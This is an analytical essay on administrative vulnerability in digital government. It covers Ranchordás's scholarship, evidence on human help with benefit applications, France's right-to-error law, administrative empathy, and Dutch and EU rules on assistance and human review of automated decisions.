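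A category that can include anyone is therefore a poor basis for rationing help. It is more useful for designing services, because an authority can assume that some users will be unable to cope at any given moment, even if it does not know which ones. It can also help an official judge whether a claimant who made a wrong entry was trying to cheat. Kohn leaves room for this, since she concludes that vulnerability may still be useful in designing social policy.

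### From vulnerable people to the law that makes them vulnerable

Ranchordás wrote in the 2020 column that "we do not know who is vulnerable and when". She now leads a project on this question, *Vulnerability in the Digital Administrative State*, with a grant from the Dutch Research Council. According to Tilburg University, its aims include defining the causes and types of vulnerability and drawing on contact with organisations that work with people in vulnerable situations. The project runs from 2023 to 2028 and pays for research teams in Tilburg and at Lund University in Sweden.

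Its early work moved attention from the citizen to the law. In July 2024 the *Tilburg Law Review* published a special issue in which specialists examined how laws, practices and policies place people in vulnerable positions. The introduction, *Kwetsbaarheid in het bestuursrecht* (Ranchordás, Spijkstra and Wolswinkel, 2024), calls vulnerability "primarily a social construct". One of its examples is a wealthy, highly educated parent seeking suitable schooling for a child with behavioural problems. This parent has all the skills of the average citizen and can still get stuck. Ranchordás, Spijkstra and Wolswinkel write that how vulnerable people are depends on how many "crocodiles" they run into, a reference to the purple crocodile, a Dutch symbol of pointless bureaucracy.

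The contributors apply the idea widely. Kempeneer and Wolswinkel, in *Administrative vulnerability in government information law*, use it for citizens who have trouble getting the information they need to scrutinise the government. *The 'Social Domain' as a Pillar of Human-Centric Administrative Law* (2024) deals with the transfer of youth care and social support to Dutch municipalities, a reform partly meant to make citizens arrange more of their own support. The reform is a good example of law creating vulnerability, because it hurts the people who are worst at arranging things. The breadth of the idea is also a drawback, because it puts a person waiting for a government document under the same heading as a family without an income, though the family is in far more trouble.

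Ranchordás stated the new emphasis most strongly in her inaugural lecture of April 2024, arguing that no one is inherently vulnerable and that policies made for an unrealistic average citizen put millions of people in vulnerable circumstances. The handbook entry calls vulnerability "an inherent feature of human identity". Although the entry appeared in 2025, it describes the EU's AI Act as a future law, so it probably doesn't reflect a later change of mind. Both statements can be true if they concern different things. Everyone is susceptible to grief, but the lawyer loses her pension only because a rule requires her to apply online by a certain date.

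The handbook entry also changes the definition of administrative vulnerability, adding the inability to "critically engage with digital government" and dropping the reference to public life. The new wording covers the Michigan claimants who reported their income correctly, since they could not examine the formula that made them look like fraudsters. But hardly anyone can examine a fraud detector, so the definition would cover almost everyone subject to one. Ranchordás and Beck accept that everyone is prone to administrative vulnerability, and describe vulnerability as a state people experience rather than a label for underprivileged groups.

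The special issue's introduction, Beck's article and the handbook entry are works of legal and social theory and do not measure how many people lose rights in this way or for how long. In May 2026 the Netherlands School of Public Administration and Utrecht University published a commissioned essay which found that essential services remain inaccessible to many people as the government digitises, according to Digital Government's *Study stresses need for tailored approach to digitalisation* (2026). Ranchordás has joined a second Swedish project, on "the AI welfare state", which Lund University lists as running from September 2025 to August 2030.

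## The help citizens should get from people, organisations and the law

If an authority cannot tell in advance which citizens will be unable to cope, it can at least offer help to anyone who asks. Ranchordás and Scarcella's 2021 article contains each step of the argument for doing so, though it never sets the argument out in this form. Everyone has rights against the state, including people who don't resemble the average citizen. Using those rights now takes skills and equipment that many people lack, and the state has withdrawn the officials who used to help. The state therefore owes these people either help or some other way to use their rights.

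### The four steps

They first assume that under the rule of law, the law gives rights to all citizens, and often to legal residents too, whatever their age, income or ability to take part in digital society. Few people would disagree. They then infer that tools made only for the average citizen create inequality "by definition". This inference needs more support, because courts accept some inequality if the reasons are good enough. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, considered a Dutch shift to online notices proportionate because so many people had internet access, as Ranchordás notes in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022).

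The second step is the best supported, since the figures on literacy and digital skills bear directly on it. The third is much weaker. Ranchordás and Scarcella point out that budget cuts left the IRS with fewer customer service agents, but they don't show how much help such officials used to give. In the 2022 article, Ranchordás mentions only the "occasional empathy" of officials and acknowledges that scholars had long criticised their hostility. She also cites the legal scholar William Simon, who complained in 1983, well before anyone could claim benefits online, that reforms to the main American welfare programme for families had left claimants with less trust and personal care.

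The argument does not need this step. If the state makes people use a channel that they cannot use, it owes them another one, whether or not it ever employed kind officials. The reason, which Ranchordás (2022) gives in *Connected but Still Excluded?*, is that citizens have no other provider to turn to. Her example is Leiden, a Dutch city that made residents pay for municipal services by card or request them online. In 2015 the National Ombudsman objected that this harmed older people and others for whom cash was still important.

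Even then, the state could remove the task instead of having a person help with it. In Estonia, the parents of a newborn receive a proposal listing the benefits they are entitled to, and only have to confirm it. Louisiana used its food benefit records to enrol thousands of people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without a separate application.

Both examples come from the 2022 article on empathy, where Ranchordás also writes that poverty requires "a fundamentally human approach with minimal automation". The Louisiana example suggests otherwise, at least where the state already holds the facts it needs. People need someone to talk to when the records are wrong, when their circumstances have just changed or when they want to contest a decision, so the case for human help is stronger in those situations than for routine claims.

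### A right, a duty or a recommendation

The 2021 article recommends human help. The 2022 article goes further, describing administrative empathy as a duty of public authorities. It says that citizens do not have a right to personal contact with officials in every case, although the heading above that text refers to a "right to meaningful contact with government". Ranchordás argues that an automated email is not enough when a decision may change someone's life, so authorities should improve their telephone lines and keep valid offline alternatives. She does not say what citizens could do if their calls went unanswered.

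Ranchordás sets a more demanding standard for these alternatives in her chapter on digital exclusion, where she writes that they should have "equivalent value" to the online service and should not be a last resort. An authority that answered online claims in a week and paper claims in three months would fail this standard, even though it still accepted paper.

She says less about organisations outside government. The same chapter calls assistance programmes essential and reports that in Britain and Denmark, charities, neighbourhood associations and libraries usually provide the support. It doesn't say that citizens are entitled to this support or that the state must pay for it. The 2021 article mentions organised volunteers only in a footnote. The footnote cites a 2003 proposal by the tax scholar Francine Lipman for government-supported clinics where volunteers would help people on low incomes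 with tax returns and correspondence all year round.

Relatives appear in these texts mainly as part of a person's circumstances. Beck and Ranchordas (2024), in *Empathy as a Public Value*, observe that a supportive partner or relative can offset the difficulties of someone with a learning disability. That is surely true, but an authority cannot plan a service around such support. A right to help from a charity or a library might be a reasonable extension of this work, but none of these texts contains an argument for one.

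### A test of human help

The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested help of this kind in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). They studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food benefits but did not receive them. One randomly chosen group received a letter saying that they probably qualified. A second group received a similar letter that also offered help from Benefits Data Trust, a charity whose staff went through the application by telephone and helped with the documents. A third group received nothing.

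| Group | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| No letter | 6% |
| Letter | 11% |
| Letter and offer of help | 18% |

The letter therefore raised enrolment by five percentage points, and the offer of help added another seven. The letter alone cost $20 for each additional person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60. These averages understate the cost of adding the help. Per 10,000 people, the letter would enrol 500 more for $10,000, while the letter with help would enrol 1,200 more for $72,000. The extra 700 people cost about $89 each, which is still very little for a benefit that can continue for years.

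However, the people who enrolled because of the offer had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without prompting. They were still poor enough to qualify, but the offer did not mainly reach the people in the greatest need. More than four in five of those offered help did not enrol. Some may not have been eligible, and people who read poorly may never have opened the letter.

The experiment also leaves part of the argument untested. It measured whether people obtained a benefit, but Ranchordás and Scarcella are at least as concerned about what happens when people make mistakes. An adviser who checks an application might prevent a false accusation of fraud two years later, but a nine-month experiment cannot detect this.

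### The costs of relying on helpers

A helper usually has to see a person's income, debts and family circumstances. The charity in Pennsylvania could write to the right people because the state had shared its Medicaid records. Ranchordás warns in her chapter on digital exclusion that some American inclusion programmes have the support of technology companies, which are not known for protecting users' privacy or telling them about profiling. Programmes for marginalised communities have also brought surveillance and social control.

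Informal help carries a different risk, since a neighbour or library volunteer who knows someone's password can see everything in the account. The Dutch government's DigiD Machtigen service partly avoids this by letting people authorise someone to act for them in particular matters without sharing their password. Formal authorisation seems better than telling volunteers not to touch passwords, because people who cannot log in will share theirs anyway.

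Citizens are normally responsible for mistakes that volunteers make on their forms. If volunteers were liable instead, very few people would probably volunteer, and charities would become reluctant to take on complicated cases, where people need them most. It would be fairer for the authority to treat the use of a recognised helper as evidence that the citizen acted in good faith. The citizen would still have to correct the form and repay any overpayment, but would not face a penalty. Ranchordás and Scarcella do not propose this, but it fits their view that authorities should forgive more mistakes.

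Critics may also worry that people who always get help will never learn to manage alone. This concern is reasonable for people who could learn with a few hours of teaching, and Ranchordás recommends digital training for adults as well as assistance. But it is a poor reason to refuse help to a bereaved lawyer who will manage well next year, or to people who will never become independent, because a benefits system exists to pay people what they are owed.

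The most serious problem is that governments can save money by closing counters while charities and relatives do the work unpaid. The Danish library volunteers were already doing such unpaid work. Help then depends on where people live and on whether a charity can fund another year. Benefits Data Trust, which provided the help in the Pennsylvania experiment, closed in 2024. Charities may still be better placed than officials to win the trust of people who fear the authorities, so governments have good reason to fund them. But the authority should keep enough staff to help people who have no charity nearby.

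### Room for mistakes

Ranchordás and Scarcella also propose remedies that do not require a helper. They support a "Taxpayer Rights Impact Statement", an idea of Leslie Book, Keith Fogg and Nina Olson, under which the IRS would systematically review how its current and planned systems affect taxpayers' rights. In Michigan, such a review could have exposed the income-spreading formula before it harmed anyone, since it would have been enough to test the formula on one worker who lost her job halfway through a quarter. But the review would have helped only if somebody had the power to stop the system. Ranchordás and Scarcella give the proposal one sentence and don't say who should have that power.

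They also want authorities to forgive more mistakes or give people more chances to correct them. Their model is France's "right to make a mistake", which they say lets citizens make a mistake in good faith "once in their lives without any legal consequences".

This account of the French law is wrong in two respects. The protection dates from August 2018 and is in Article L123-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. It covers people who, for the first time, break a rule that applies to them, or who make a factual slip when they report their circumstances. "First time" refers to that particular rule, so a mistake about housing benefit at 25 does not remove the protection when someone later breaks a different rule for the first time.

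People must correct the mistake, either on their own initiative or by the deadline the authority sets when it asks them to. If they do, the authority may not fine them or withhold a benefit they are due, but they may have to repay money they should not have received. The protection does not apply to fraud or bad faith, which the authority has to prove. It also has exceptions for matters such as public health, safety and the environment.

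Suppose a Michigan claimant misunderstood a question and received $2,400 too much. Under a rule like the French one, she would repay the $2,400 but would not have to pay the $9,600 penalty. The rule might have done less for Dutch parents who had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit because they were €200 short. The authority was formally recovering money, not imposing a fine, so a ban on penalties would have helped them only if judges had treated the recovery as a penalty.

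In her 2022 article, Ranchordás is more careful about the French law. She refers to "first-time mistakes" and warns that the right may promise too much. She also discusses a government website that lists common mistakes and gives checklists for events such as a birth or a death in the family. She admits that the site reaches only people who are already online and can find it.

### Empathy and the trouble with exceptions

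Ranchordás and Scarcella end the 2021 article by calling for "more administrative empathy", and Ranchordás develops the idea in the 2022 article. She treats it as a duty to find out how a situation looks from the citizen's side, not as pity. Before any decision, the authority should ask whether it needs to automate the service and whether different kinds of people can use it. After a decision, it should sometimes forgive a citizen whose illness, poverty or other serious difficulty explains a mistake. It might accept a late appeal, allow more time for evidence or hold another hearing, or it might have to prove what its software has detected.

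Her Dutch example is a January 2020 case in which the country's highest administrative court excused people who had missed a deadline. The notice about a building permit had appeared under an inconspicuous tab called "Other Information". The court had previously been strict about such delays. Almost anyone could have missed the notice, not only people who were ill or poor.

Two years later, in *The Invisible Citizen*, Ranchordás seems to take much of this back. She describes calls for a more individual approach, with exceptions to the rules on deadlines and the burden of proof, as "problematic and unrealistic". Such exceptions would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. If one official accepts an appeal that is three weeks late and a colleague rejects another that is equally late, the citizen who was rejected has a fair complaint. She concludes that tailor-made solutions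 should remain exceptional and proportionate.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the 2022 article had already rejected "numerous individual exceptions" and limited forgiveness to exceptional circumstances. But the article's main examples of what authorities could relax included deadlines and the burden of proof, which the later chapter uses as examples of the problem. Ranchordás did shift her emphasis from what an official might do for one person to how the whole system treats everyone.

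Beck and Ranchordás offer one way to reconcile the two positions. They argue that empathy mainly concerns the citizen's experience and need not change the outcome. Their example is the Dutch Research Council, which used to tell applicants that they had been unsuccessful if their number was missing from a list. A letter thanking them for their effort would have been kinder, without taking a grant from anyone else. They also describe a programme in Bangladesh in which senior officials try to use public services outside their own field, without official privileges, and then use what they have learned to examine their own agency's services.

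This version of empathy avoids unequal treatment, but it gives up too much. A sympathetic letter is worth having when the decision is right, but it would probably insult a family wrongly told to repay €9,000. Beck and Ranchordás go further elsewhere in the chapter and argue that fair outcomes sometimes require unequal treatment.

A better solution is to write leniency into the general rule. If everyone may correct a first mistake before the authority imposes a penalty, no official has to decide who deserves mercy. This matters because officials show empathy unevenly. One study that Ranchordás cites found that their empathy often depends on how citizens approach them, and other researchers fear that officials may show it only to people like themselves. Beck and Ranchordás also acknowledge that in countries where people distrust the government, empathy may look like a cover for favouritism.

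Human help fits this solution well because helpers, like the adviser in Pennsylvania, help people meet the same conditions as everyone else rather than ask for an exception. Some people will still need an exception, such as a man who was in hospital throughout the appeal period, but fewer people should need one if the rules allow for ordinary mistakes and somebody is available to explain the form.

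### Help and human review in the law

Dutch law has long allowed people to have someone assist or represent them when they deal with a public authority. This right is of little use to people who have nobody to ask. In 2023 the Netherlands adopted an act modernising electronic communication with public authorities (the *Wet modernisering elektronisch bestuurlijk verkeer*), planned to take effect on 1 January 2026. The act also requires authorities to provide appropriate support to people who deal with them.

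This is close to what Ranchordás asked for in 2022, because it places the duty on the authority and does not require people to prove they are vulnerable. But "appropriate" is vague. One municipality might provide a staffed desk, while another might argue that a telephone line is enough. The duty also does not give each citizen a right to a personal helper. Its value will depend on whether judges consider it when deciding the consequences of a citizen's mistake, for example by excusing a missed deadline when the authority offered no usable help.

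European law gives more attention to human review than to human help. A helper works with the citizen, usually before the authority decides, while a reviewer works for the authority and checks the software's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, and Ranchordás and Scarcella add that Article 23 allows governments to restrict people's data protection rights for tax purposes.

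Human review of automated decisions let many errors through in both Michigan and the Netherlands, and Ranchordás writes that rules keeping a human in the loop "do not suffice". An independent helper could have told the reviewer something not in the file, such as why a form contained the wrong date. Review also does not help people who give up at the login page, because the authority never makes a decision about them.
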